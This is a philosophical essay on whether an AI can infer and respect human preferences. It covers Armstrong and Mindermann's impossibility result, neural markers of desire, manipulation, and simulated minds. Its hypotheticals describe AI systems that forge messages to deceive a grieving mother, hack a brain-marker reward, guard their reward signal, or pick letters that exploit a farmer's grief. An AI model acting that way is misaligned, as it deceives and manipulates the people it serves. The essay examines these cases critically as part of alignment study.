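Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a result about cases of this kind. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. Such programs usually assume that people do what best satisfies their own desires, apart from random errors. But many human errors are systematic, and a program that treats an error as a choice will infer the wrong desire.

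Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward, *R*, says how much she wants to take each possible action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner, *p*, turns rewards into behaviour, and includes all her skill, ignorance and bias. Her policy, π, is the list of what she would do in every situation. The two parts fit her behaviour if

*p*(*R*) = π.

In "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents", Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, π, which specifies what she would do in any situation, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. A Laplacean who attended only to people's movements would be in this position. He knows that π results from her reward function, which represents what she wants, and her planner, which turns rewards into actions, but he knows neither of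 the two. Any reward function fits π, because he can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs π.

Suppose Ann is at a party, and she eats a slice of cake that is on the table. Here are four accounts of why.

| What Ann wants | Reward for eating it | Reward for leaving it | How she plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | Does what has the higher reward |
| To avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Does what has the lower reward |
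| Nothing | 0 | 0 | Eats cake by rote, whatever the rewards |
| Health | 0 | 1 | Does what has the higher reward, unless something sweet is within reach |

All four predict that she eats the cake. It seems we could choose between them if we knew more about her. Suppose Ann walks past cake shops without going in, asks her host to put the rest of the cake in the kitchen, and says the next day that she wishes she hadn't eaten any. Most people would conclude that she wants to be healthy and is weak-willed.

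But the other accounts can be adjusted to fit all this. Perhaps Ann wants to eat cake at parties, to walk past cake shops and to say "I wish I hadn't". In general, we can define a reward that is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for everything else. A planner that always takes the highest immediate reward will then reproduce her policy exactly. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, Ann wants to avoid everything she does but always chooses the action with the lowest reward, so her policy is the same. She could also want nothing and follow that policy by rote. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs of planner and reward degenerate.

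The accounts imply different ways to help Ann. A kind host would offer her another slice if she simply wants cake, but take the plate away if she wants health. Armstrong and Mindermann quote an earlier theorem about how badly a helper can do when he has no idea which reward is right. A policy's regret is the difference between the best achievable result and the result the policy achieves. According to the theorem, whichever policy the helper follows, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the worst regret possible.

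### Why simplicity does not decide

Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One would expect this to eliminate the Ann who plans backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not, using Kolmogorov complexity as the measure of simplicity. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and reward that fit Ann can apply one to the other and get her policy. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
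2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines. So whatever the sensible pair is, a pair with exactly the opposite desires is about equally simple.

This holds in any reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-letter name, but they would first have to know which pair is sensible. Counting running time as well as length does not penalize the interpretation in which Ann acts by rote, because its planner takes no longer to run than the policy does.

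Suppose, for example, that the shortest description of Ann's policy takes a million bits, and that the rote account adds 100 bits to it while the sensible account adds 5,000. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, the rote account is 2⁴⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann gave reasons to expect that the sensible account is longer, though they did not prove it. The account would have to specify how far Ann falls short of her own aims in every situation, and her policy doesn't contain this information. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for products, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of Ann would have to separate how much of her offer for a box of chocolates came from such digits and how much from liking chocolate.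 People also disagree about these judgements. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument. Any verdict on Ann therefore contains information about whoever is judging her.

If Ann does have desires and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program that describes her policy may be built from them. The rote account would then amount to the claim that she does by rote whatever a weak-willed person who wanted to be healthy would do. Someone who took the program apart might find her desires inside, even though he could not have found them by comparing the lengths of whole accounts. But nothing guarantees that the program's parts would match what people call desires. Adding two minus signs to a program also lengthens it by only a few bits, which is little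 evidence for deciding whether Ann wants cake or hates it.

The result also affects Millhouse's proposal that a pattern is more real when a simpler interpretation is enough to find it. That test distinguishes a chess game from a random Life board, but by itself it would not distinguish Ann from her opposite.

### How far neural data would narrow the choice

A physically detailed predictor has information about how Ann's brain produces her policy, as well as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds two more tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his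 confidence that he will. These two desires are exact opposites, but either would explain her call.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if that chance is below a half. But reading the code helps only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning. Neurons aren't labelled, so someone would first have to establish what each pattern of activity in Alice's brain stands for.

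The predictor could make some progress by experiment. A planner determines what Ann would do for every possible reward, but her actual behaviour shows only what she does for one. If the predictor could change what she wants in its simulation and nothing else, only an Ann who acts by rote would carry on as before. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did something similar with rats. They trained the rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave them the pellets together with a drug that made them ill. When the rats next had access to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less. Adams found that rats with much longer training went on pressing.

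This is good evidence that the first rats were pursuing the pellets and the second rats were acting from habit. It rests on the assumption that illness changed what the rats wanted and not how they planned. Almost everybody would accept that assumption, but it isn't itself a measurement.

The backwards Ann is harder to rule out this way. Suppose the predictor finds brain activity that rises when Ann gets something and makes her more likely to do the same again. We would call it a reward signal. Someone who thought she planned backwards would call it a penalty signal, and would add that Ann learns to repeat whatever is penalised. Both descriptions fit the same facts about every neuron. Here Lewis's constraints do seem to settle the question. Part of what we mean by a desire is that people tend to act to fulfil it, so a state that always led them away from its object would not be a desire for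 that object. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this sort normative, but this one looks more like part of what the word "want" means.

Lewis's rationalization principle and charity may support different answers about whether Ann wants cake or health. Rationalization favours cake, since it requires us to ascribe desires that make her action the best one available. Charity may favour health, particularly if we would want to be healthy in her place. Like the thief, Ann may fit no interpretation perfectly.

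More detail about Ann's brain might even add to the candidates for what she wanted. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in part of their brains would not seek food, but still made the facial movements that go with pleasure when a researcher put sugar in their mouths. If people are similar, the predictor might discover that one system in Ann's brain pulled her towards the cake, another would determine how much she enjoyed it, and a third produced her resolution to eat less. It could calculate exactly how strong each was when she picked up the fork, but it would need a rule to determine which of them amounted to what she wanted.

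### Values in the model and the rule for finding them

Wentworth calls such a rule an embedding. In *Alignment By Default* he considers a model that simulates every molecule in some human beings. In one sense the model contains all there is to know about their values, because it contains them just as the people themselves do. It can predict anything their values will lead them to do. But to use those values, for instance as a goal for an AI, someone has to say which features of the molecules they are, and the model's accuracy doesn't settle that.

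Wentworth points out that trees present the same problem. A molecular model of a forest contains every tree, but it doesn't identify which molecules belong to one. This comparison makes the problem somewhat less mysterious. People largely agree about what counts as a tree, and they could label enough examples for a program to learn the rule. With values, it is less clear what they should label. Wentworth admits that nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for, so researchers might not recognise the right one even if they found it.

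The AI alignment writer Charlie Steiner argues that training an AI to predict better will not teach it what people want. In his example, someone wants an AI to learn that she would like to eat a strawberry. He says a designer could not achieve this just by letting the AI build the most accurate model of the world it can and then adding a rule that one object in it, the human, has desires. When we say that she wants to eat a strawberry, "eat" and "strawberry" belong to the same rough picture of the world as her desire, one in which a strawberry is something to pick, buy or swallow rather than a cloud of particles. To understand her desire, the AI needs this whole picture, not only a special model of her.

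Steiner argues that training for accuracy would not produce the picture, because the AI already has a more accurate model and each correction would push the picture towards it. Penalising the AI for using too much computation would make it simplify, but he doubts that this would be enough. People use belief-desire psychology partly because it is efficient, but their ideas about the mind have changed over history, so efficiency alone cannot have determined them. An AI that found its own simplification might arrive at a psychology that no human would recognise. He concludes that the AI needs information from people about how they understand one another.

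Steiner is right that an accurate prediction does not favour one rule for finding desires over another. His argument is weaker against limited predictors that form something close to our concepts unprompted, and language models have already received a great deal of information from people about people. But even a predictor with a clear internal category for what Ann wants would need a reason to use it rather than a related one, such as what she will choose or what she will say she wants.

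He also notices a problem in separating the person from the rest of the world. Many schemes for learning values assume that every signal the AI receives comes from an agent with goals, when in fact the whole universe produces those signals. If Ann asks for cake after seeing an advertisement, a very capable AI might do best by modelling Ann, her telephone and the advertiser as a single source, and the goals it inferred would not belong to any particular person.

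### Attempts to supply the missing assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann wanted to find the weakest assumptions that would let a program infer the rest from data, and did not conclude that the task is hopeless. One approach is to specify in advance the mistakes people might make. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote programs that inferred preferences and biases together. In one example, someone sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A program that includes a model of temptation can infer that he would have preferred the café, especially if on other days he takes a longer route that avoids the shop. This approach handles Ann's cake well, but because the programmers had already decided that giving in to what is nearest is a bias and not a preference.

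Another approach lets the program learn the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an attempt that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. This starting point helps where simplicity could not, because the program is unlikely to end up modelling Ann as someone who plans backwards. It may well still treat a lasting weakness as a desire.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that assuming people are perfectly rational still leaves far too much open about what they want if we don't also know what they believe. They describe a system only by how it responds to what it senses. An observer may ascribe to it any combination of a goal and a set of beliefs about its surroundings, provided that its behaviour would give it the best chance of reaching the goal if the beliefs were true. They prove that for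 every deterministic system there is at least one such combination for which no other behaviour would do as well.

The proof relies on a trick, which is that we can always ascribe to a system the belief that doing anything other than what it actually does would permanently ruin its chances of getting what it wants. Ann might believe that everything she cares about depends on her eating this slice of cake now. A more plausible alternative is that she wants to be healthy and thinks cake is good for her. On this interpretation, she plans perfectly and has the same desire as the weak-willed Ann.

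McGregor and colleagues also show how goals can distort the beliefs that an observer infers. Suppose a woman needs to get at least one message to a colleague. There is a 90 per cent chance that her first message arrived. If it did, he is now at the office, and if it did not, he is at home. She can send one more. Writing to the office would leave her chance of success at 90 per cent, because the message would reach him only if he already had the first. Writing to his home raises it to 100 per cent, so she writes there. An observer who assumed that she writes to wherever she thinks he is would wrongly infer that she thinks he is at home. In effect, the agent always reasons as if it had not yet succeeded, and McGregor and colleagues derive a rule for updating ascribed beliefs that allows for this.

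They acknowledge that their framework does not determine which ascriptions are better than others, and they suspect that the answer depends on the limits on what real agents can compute. That seems a promising way to rule out the sillier ascriptions, since a brain would need a great deal of room to store a separate belief about the disastrous consequences of each thing Ann doesn't do.

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, published in 2019, is the most ambitious attempt to write the whole rule down. It is a computer program that assumes unlimited computing power and, much as Lewis did for Karl, a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. For each brain, it looks for the decision procedure that best explains what the brain does, taking into account how simple each candidate is and how rational it makes the person. It also allows for preferences about one's own preferences, so it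 could distinguish Ann's wish to stop wanting cake from her desire for cake. Nobody could ever run it on a real brain, but it turns vague principles like Lewis's into definite instructions, so critics can see exactly what it assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not refute it, because the program does not rely on simplicity alone, but somebody had to decide how much weight to give rationality relative to simplicity.

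Wentworth hopes that if a network trained for prediction already contains a simple embedding of human values, a second system could learn to use it from examples of what people want. The examples would have to be good enough for the system to find the right part of the network, but not so detailed that it learned to predict the labellers' mistakes instead. He put the chance of this working at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming such an embedding exists, and was unsure whether any set of examples could meet both conditions.

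The predictor could also get its assumptions from the people it models. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, which they could not do unless they shared some assumptions. The predictor could simulate everyone who knows Ann and ask them, and Ann herself, whether she wanted the cake. But people's answers to questions about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Ann might say yes if the predictor asked about the party first, but no if it asked about her health first.

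## Respecting preferences that prediction does not need

Even if somebody found the right rule for reading people's desires off a physical model, a predictor would not have to use it. It could forecast which present Ann will like, and whether she will take a second slice of cake, without ever applying the rule. This suggests an argument that accurate prediction does not by itself make a system treat people well:

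1. Respecting someone's preference means giving weight to what she wants when deciding what to do.
2. A system with no notion of wanting can give weight to what she wants only by accident.
3. Perfect prediction of people requires no notion of wanting.
4. So a system can predict people perfectly and still fail to respect their preferences.

The third premise is true of a Laplacean predictor but doubtful for predictors with limited computing power, which would probably save computation by representing people's aims.

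The first premise is right if "giving weight" to a preference means more than taking account of it. A burglar who finds out when a family wants to go on holiday takes account of their wishes, but he does not treat those wishes as a reason to let them have what they want. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so a doctor who refuses a patient a useless drug may still have given weight to his wish. It is also not enough to act as another person wants. If a man keeps quiet after midnight only because his record player is broken, his neighbour sleeps well, but he isn't respecting her wish to sleep, and the noise will return when he mends the player. Even if she cares only about the quiet, she needs to know what it depends on if she wants to count on it next week.

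The second premise is false as it stands, because a machine with no notion of wanting could follow the ward's rule against pressing drinks on patients who push them away, which is designed to protect their wishes. But if a thirsty patient with a tremor knocks the cup away, a nurse sees that he wanted the water and offers it again, while a machine that has only the rule leaves him thirsty. So the premise should allow for arrangements made by someone who has the notion of wanting, which work reliably only in the kinds of case that person foresaw. The notion must also include any internal category that does the same job, whatever its name.

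With these changes the argument seems sound, but it shows only that a predictor could be perfectly accurate and still mistreat people.

### Protecting a marker in the brain

A designer might try to give the system a physical substitute for the concept of desire, which it lacks. Neuroscientists would find some brain activity that goes with desire, and the designer would tell the system to protect that activity.

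If the brain activity marks the presence of a desire, protecting it would be perverse, since the surest way to keep someone wanting food is to keep her hungry. The designer would do better to choose activity that is strong while a desire is unfulfilled and fades when it is fulfilled, and tell the system to keep that activity low. But a brain can register only that a desire seems fulfilled, and whether it really is fulfilled usually depends on things outside the brain.

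Ruth's son is on a trawler in a storm, and she wants him to get home alive. Her marker reads 100 while she fears for him and would fall to 10 if she believed he was safe. Sending a lifeboat would give him an 80 per cent chance of survival, compared with 10 per cent without one. Sending Ruth a forged message in his name would have a 95 per cent chance of convincing her that he was safe. The system chooses the action with the lowest expected marker reading.

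| What the system does | Expected reading | Chance that her son survives |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a lifeboat, and she hears the result | 28 | 80% |
| Sends a lifeboat, but no news can reach her | 100 | 80% |
| Forges a message from him | 14.5 | 10% |
| Lowers the reading with an electrode | 10 | 10% |

The system prefers the electrode, and it prefers the forgery to the lifeboat. Better prediction makes this worse, because a perfect predictor would know exactly which message Ruth would believe. It would also have to keep deceiving her. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that values only its own reward signal. Such an AI would put all available resources into increasing the signal and protecting it from disruption, because it could always find a use for one more backup. A system that valued only the reading in Ruth's brain would have the same sort of reason to guard against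 anyone who might tell her the truth.

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, imagines humans who serve ants and feel deep satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater near a colony. They end up covering much of the land with anteater farms so that they can release the animals beside the colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before anyone kills it. The signal here is in the helpers' heads rather than in the heads of those they serve, but it has likewise stopped serving its purpose, which was to protect the ants. Conitzer adds that nobody could explain the problem to the ants, because they could not grasp the idea of an anteater farm.

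The designer could forbid electrodes and forgeries, but she would be relying on her own understanding of what Ruth wants to choose each prohibition. Or she could look for the brain activity that represents Ruth's son being at home and tell the system to bring about whatever that activity represents. This is a better idea, but the system would have to work out what the activity represents, so it would need the notion that the marker was meant to replace.

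Charlie Steiner has argued that an AI needs people's own rough concepts to understand their desires. In *The AI is the model*, Steiner considers whether the AI could use those concepts just once, to make a finished list scoring every possible course of events by how well it suits people. The list would have to cover whole histories, because people care about how long things last and how they change. Steiner thinks this list would be far too big to build or use, so the AI would have to keep consulting its model of people while it planned. A Laplacean could handle a list that size, but somebody would still have to determine the scores.

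Ruth wants her son to live, not just to feel that he has, so defending the marker by saying that only her feelings matter gives up on respecting her preferences. In 1974, Nozick himself gave the best-known argument against the view that only feelings matter. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and thought most of us would refuse to spend our lives in it because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

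### Managing people and reasoning with them

A system that got Ruth's son home might still treat her only as something to handle. The English philosopher P. F. Strawson described what is missing from such treatment in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). He was asking whether determinism, the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, would leave room for blame. He approached the question through what he called reactive attitudes, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings. We feel these in response to the goodwill or ill will that people show us, and not only to what happens to us. If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help me or showing contempt, but I will resent it only in the second case. If I benefit from a plan that had nothing to do with me, I have no reason to be grateful.

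Some excuses, such as "he didn't know" or "he was pushed", remove resentment without changing how we see the person. Others, such as "he's only a child" or a report of severe mental illness, lead us to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which we see the person as somebody to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". We may still fear, pity or even love him. We may talk and negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to reason with him.

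A system that used only the physical stance would treat everyone this way. Talking to Ruth would be one of its ways of influencing her behaviour, along with drugs and electrodes. But Strawson argued that knowing the physical causes of what she does doesn't force anyone to take the objective attitude. We take that attitude towards a deluded man because he is deluded, not because his behaviour has causes. If determinism is true, everybody's behaviour has causes, but that can't make everybody abnormal.

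Strawson also thought that people could not keep up the objective attitude towards everyone. We can adopt it towards normal adults for a while, as a relief from "the strains of involvement", to help with policy or out of curiosity. But he considered it practically inconceivable that a theory could make us give up personal relationships altogether. If we could choose whether to give them up, he thought we should decide by what human life would gain or lose, whether or not determinism is true.

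Strawson's reply is reassuring about people who learn that physics can predict their neighbours, but much less so about machines, because its second part relies on human nature. A machine need not find the objective attitude tiring or lonely, so it will have a different attitude only if somebody gives it one.

The boundary between the two attitudes isn't sharp. Strawson allowed that parents combine them, treating a child more and more as someone to reason with as she grows up. A psychoanalyst suspends his ordinary reactions to a patient in order to make that suspension unnecessary. Bennett, a sympathetic critic, tried to work out exactly why the attitudes conflict and admitted that he had failed, and Strawson did not take up the problem. The examples of the parent and the psychoanalyst suggest testing a machine that manages somebody for her own good by whether it leaves her better able to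 judge for herself.

### Whether a mechanical explanation displaces reasons

Reasoning with someone makes sense only if reasons can affect what he does. A complete physical account of his behaviour may seem to rule this out, and Dennett's *Mechanism and Responsibility* discusses examples that give this impression. In one, a man cannot say the word "father". A psychoanalyst blames unconscious hatred, and a layman guesses that the man has made a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of his brain, and both other explanations fail.

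Dennett replies that the example misleads because the mechanical explanation is so short. A lesion makes the man unable to say "father" whatever anyone tells him or offers him. If a physiologist instead produced twenty volumes of fine print describing everything that controls a man's behaviour, they would have to include how he responds to evidence and argument, so they would not show that he ignores either. Likewise, a calculator that works properly has to answer 108 when someone multiplies 18 by 6, and this casts no doubt on the answer.

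Arguments are also causes. They set the air vibrating, move eardrums and change the listener's brain. So even if something caused a man's action, someone might still have talked him out of it, because an argument beforehand would have changed the causes. Dennett thinks the important distinction is whether an influence works as information or by "short-circuit". If I creep up behind someone and yell "flinch, please!", he will flinch, but not because I asked him to.

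This distinction helps with a case that Malcolm found troubling. A boy misses a ball and runs after it. A technician can predict every movement of his limbs from the states of his nervous system, without considering where the ball is, or, "what is worse", can steer him by changing those states. Malcolm thought that enough demonstrations of either kind would make us stop believing that desires influence people. But only steering makes the ball irrelevant to where the boy runs, because he would run wherever the technician sent him. When the technician merely predicts, light from the ball still reaches the boy's eyes and changes the states that the technician reads, so the boy would have run left if the ball had rolled left.

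### Any causal route

A predictor that only observes people does not interfere with their reasons for acting. If it also uses its forecasts to influence them, it can choose any available means, including ones that bypass their reasoning. The physical stance, which treats people only as physical systems, gives it no grounds for preferring to offer them reasons instead.

Suppose such a system is set the goal of getting a farmer to sell a field. It tries 10,000 letters on a simulation of him and finds 40 that would get him to sign. Some offer a good price. Others work because they would arrive the day after a funeral, or because a phrase would remind him of his father. The system records only whether he signs, so it rates all 40 letters equally.

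A designer could have the system test each letter by changing the price from £500,000 to £50,000, leaving everything else alone, and rejecting the letter if the farmer would still sign. This is a purely physical calculation, but somebody has to recognise that the price is a reason for selling and that the turn of phrase is not. The test would let through a letter that lied about the price. Dennett treats lies separately, because a liar exploits someone's judgement without bypassing it.

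There may be many short-circuits to find. Dennett describes a digger wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes inside to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. A designer could correct this fault and then the next, but Dennett argues no finite mechanism can respond sensibly to everything that might happen to it. Human beings are finite mechanisms too, with faults that are harder to find. In one of his examples, a scientist learns enough about one man's brain to discover that flashing the letters of the alphabet at a certain speed would make the man believe that Mao is God. Dennett thinks people discovered hypnotism and brainwashing by luck. A perfect predictor could search for such methods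 systematically, one person at a time.

He also argues that implanting a belief is harder than it sounds. A man called Tom, who was an only child, finds himself saying at a party that he has an older brother in Cleveland. There are three ways the story could go:

- Someone asks the brother's name. Tom is baffled, thinks back over his childhood, and drops the belief.
- He answers "Sam" and tells stories about growing up together, because the tampering has replaced a large part of his memory.
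- He insists that he is an only child and has a brother in Cleveland, and no argument moves him.

In the first story, Tom's judgement is intact and he rejects the belief. In the second, whether we hold him responsible depends on whether a reasonable man taking normal care would have found the fraud. In the third, his judgement has broken down, and we would not hold him responsible for what he does as a result. Dennett concludes that an implanted belief lasts as a belief only if it can withstand conflict with the rest of what a person knows. This gives Tom some protection against a clumsy neurosurgeon but very little against a perfect predictor, which could foresee every check he would make and implant only beliefs that would pass them.

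Dennett worried that people would partly abandon the intentional stance, though he did not expect anyone to abandon it completely. Until recently, he wrote, the only generally effective way to get people to do what you wanted was to treat them as persons. Even threats, bribes and torture appeal to a person's reasons. Drugs, surgery and hypnosis had begun to offer an alternative, and he thought the hard cases would be those in which somebody uses them for a person's own good, for example to make him stop wanting to smoke. A physically detailed predictor would make these methods easy to use. Bypassing someone's judgement might even take less calculation than persuading him.

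### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Giving the system a notion of wanting would remove only one obstacle to respect. Dennett criticised Strawson for conflating the choice to treat something as a rational agent, which is the intentional stance, with the choice to commit oneself morally to it, which Dennett called the personal stance. A hunter who works out what a tiger believes and wants in order to kill it takes the intentional stance without the personal one. The personal stance does require the intentional stance, since a gardener's devotion to her flowers is not a moral commitment to them. Dennett described the moral choice as relative to the chooser's own ends and "not provably right or wrong", and Wilson notes that Dennett ties it to the same pragmatic criteria as the ascription of intentions. If Dennett is right, no fact the system could discover would compel it to care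 about the people it predicts.

For the same reason, a superintelligent AI could know what people mean when they tell it to make them happy and still harm them. If the goal its makers gave it depends only on the effects of some pleasant drug, it may put them on a drip of that drug for life, even though it knows exactly what they meant and that they would be horrified. An AI clever enough to be dangerous may well be clever enough to understand what people want, as some hopeful arguments about superintelligence assume, but that makes people safe only if the AI's goal depends on what they want.

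A simple formula separates the two abilities. Let *G*(*a*) be how well action *a* serves the AI's other goals, and *S*(*a*) how well it gives people what they want. The AI chooses the action with the highest value of

*G*(*a*) + *w* × *S*(*a*),

where *w* is the weight it gives to what people want. Say that a dam would flood a village. Building it scores 10 for *G* and −20 for *S*, and not building it scores 0 for both. An AI with *w* = 1 that wrongly put *S* at −5 would build the dam, and learning the truth would stop it. An AI with *w* = 0 would build the dam in either case. Knowing exactly how much the villagers want to stay would only help it to plan around their protests.

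Telling the AI to work out what people really value, once it is clever enough, and then to adopt those values is a risky way to avoid choosing *w*. Programmers have to build this instruction into an early version that cannot yet understand it, using tests they devise. If the tests are slightly wrong, the later version may detect the mistake clearly and have no reason to correct it.

In this reply, programmers write an AI's goals by hand. Developers now train models on many human judgements, so a model might acquire some concern for what people want while learning what they want. Developers still have to train the model to have that concern, because better forecasts alone will not produce it.

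A system could also care about our preferences without being able to determine what they are. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans are wholly devoted to ants and set up a council to determine what the ants would want if they understood physics. The council decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. A superintelligence wholly devoted to our preferences might have the same trouble with options that we cannot conceive of.

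### If there were no desires to respect

So far we have assumed that people have desires, whether or not the predictor needs the concept. The question is harder if beliefs and desires are not needed even for explanation. This would not prove that they do not exist, since Sober showed that we can stop needing a belief to explain anything and still have our evidence for it. But eliminative materialists conclude that beliefs and desires do not exist, and if that is right, it is unclear what would happen to our duties.

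The view that our duties to respect preferences would lapse gives no one a reason to treat people worse. Malcolm argued that if neurophysiology explains all our movements, nobody has any desires or intentions, and without preferences there is nothing to respect or violate. Dennett agreed at least that anyone who gave up the intentional stance altogether would abandon morality and responsibility too. But permission belongs to the same group of ideas as duty and would lapse with it, so a predictor would not have permission to do as it liked with people. Nor could anyone decide to take advantage of the situation, because deciding involves intentions.

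It is more plausible that some duties would survive because they never depended on beliefs and desires. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, contrasts kicking over a little pyramid of pebbles with kicking a dog. Kicking the pyramid may wrong whoever built it but cannot wrong the pebbles, whereas kicking the dog wrongs the dog, even if its owner gave permission, because the dog can suffer. An eliminative materialist who denies that there are beliefs can still accept that pain exists. But duties based on experience alone would leave much out. They would forbid hurting Ruth but not deceiving her about her son for the rest of her life, if she never found out. It would also be hard to explain on this basis why we should carry out the wishes of the dead.

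To keep our duties to respect people's preferences, an eliminative materialist would need a concept to replace desire. Doctors kept saving lives after biologists gave up vital spirit, because their duties depended only on telling the living from the dead, which they could still do. Using a mature neuroscience, they would likewise have to be able to tell a patient who refuses an operation from one whose arm jerks involuntarily when he sees the consent form. They would also have to be able to identify what the patient is refusing, because a man who refuses to lose his leg may welcome a blood transfusion. A concept that allowed all this would describe states that things in the world could fulfil or frustrate. The claim that there are no desires would then seem to be only a dispute about how the brain stores them.

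On Dennett's mild realism, Ruth's preferences are still there to respect, because the pattern in her behaviour exists whether or not a predictor uses it or an explanation mentions it. This seems the best answer if beliefs and desires turn out to be merely unnecessary. But it establishes only that her preferences exist, which is not enough to show that they matter morally. Her breathing makes a real pattern too, and nobody has a duty to preserve its rhythm for its own sake. The example of Stich's puppets, which are as predictable from the intentional stance as people are, also suggests that predictability is not what makes a believer matter morally. A mild realist needs some further reason to care about this pattern more than others, perhaps that Ruth cares how her life goes, or that she can suffer when it goes badly. A mild realist must also accept that if two interpretations of her are equally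 good, there may be no fact about which one a well-meaning helper should follow.

### When the model is a person

Predicting people in enough physical detail raises a different moral problem, because it may create new beliefs and desires. A neuron-by-neuron simulation that reproduces everything Ruth's brain does also reproduces whatever makes the intentional stance work on her. By Dennett's definition, the simulated Ruth then has beliefs and desires, even if the predictor ran the simulation so that it could do without them.

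Yudkowsky suggests in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that the best way to predict a person may be a model so detailed that it is a person, just as people best predicted the planets by modelling where each one was from moment to moment. If a predictor ran such a model of Yudkowsky to predict his answer to "Who are you and are you conscious?", the model would answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason that he would. A predictor may also consider many such models of everyone it meets and discard each one that fails, and Yudkowsky fears that trillions of people could die this way.

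In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls such harms "mind crime". To learn about human psychology, an AI might create vast numbers of conscious simulations, expose them to various stimuli, and destroy them once they were no longer useful, as scientists do with laboratory rats. He does not say that creating them is always wrong, since a lot depends on what their lives are like. In *Do simulated lives matter?*, Chalmers asks when someone may create a simulation and when someone may end one.

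Whether a simulation feels anything is disputed. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful copy of a human brain would be conscious, whatever it is made of. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same experiences have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on a chip. They also think that running a program twice produces twice as much experience, other things being equal. If so, a predictor that simulated a thousand ways of breaking bad news to Ruth would cause a thousand times the grief of telling her once, in addition to the grief she feels when she hears the news herself.

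In their view, whoever creates a mind with moral status must consider its welfare, and nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can consent. They also think society may have to monitor and restrict what an AI does to others inside its private thought. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* similarly suggests that machines with experiences, desires and the capacity to make their own decisions could matter in their own right. A simulated Ruth would have all three if the real one does, and she would presumably not want to be created for a few seconds just to be given bad news.

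A predictor with no notion of wanting could record her objection only as another event. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett notes a recurring idea that whether something counts as a person depends partly on the attitude others take towards it. Applied to simulations, this idea would have the ugly result that a predictor could avoid owing them anything by never regarding them as people. Dennett's reply to Nozick suggests a better view. The intentional stance would work on the simulated Ruth if anyone adopted it, even if the predictor never does.

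Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard that he called a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI would apply to a model before running it. The test may return "don't know" any number of times, but it must never clear a model that is a person. Nobody has a useful test of this kind, and Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains some of the difficulties. A model can be a person without being an exact copy of anyone, so leaving out some detail may not prevent it from being one. The test could not clear every simulation of gravity, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could encode a computer that runs a person. We also cannot simply ask an AI to work out what we would count as a person after long reflection, because it might simulate people to answer.

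In comments on that page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that an AI with even a rough idea of its designers' views would know that they disliked the worst cases, and could ask about doubtful ones or avoid them. Yudkowsky answered that getting from a rough idea to a reliable one might require simulating people. They disagree mainly about how much a system can learn about human judgement without reproducing it. Language models answer moral questions easily, which gives Christiano some support, though nobody can yet say for certain what happens inside them.

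Bostrom thinks uncertainty is a reason for caution. He imagines two pest exterminators about to release gas into a sealed building when one hears what may be a knock. The other says that since they aren't sure, they should go ahead. To avoid such recklessness, Bostrom suggests adapting the rules for animal experiments, which require scientists to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them, and spare them pain. A predictor that followed the adapted rules would forecast Ruth's reaction from a rough account of what she believes and wants, and would simulate her brain only when that account was not good enough.
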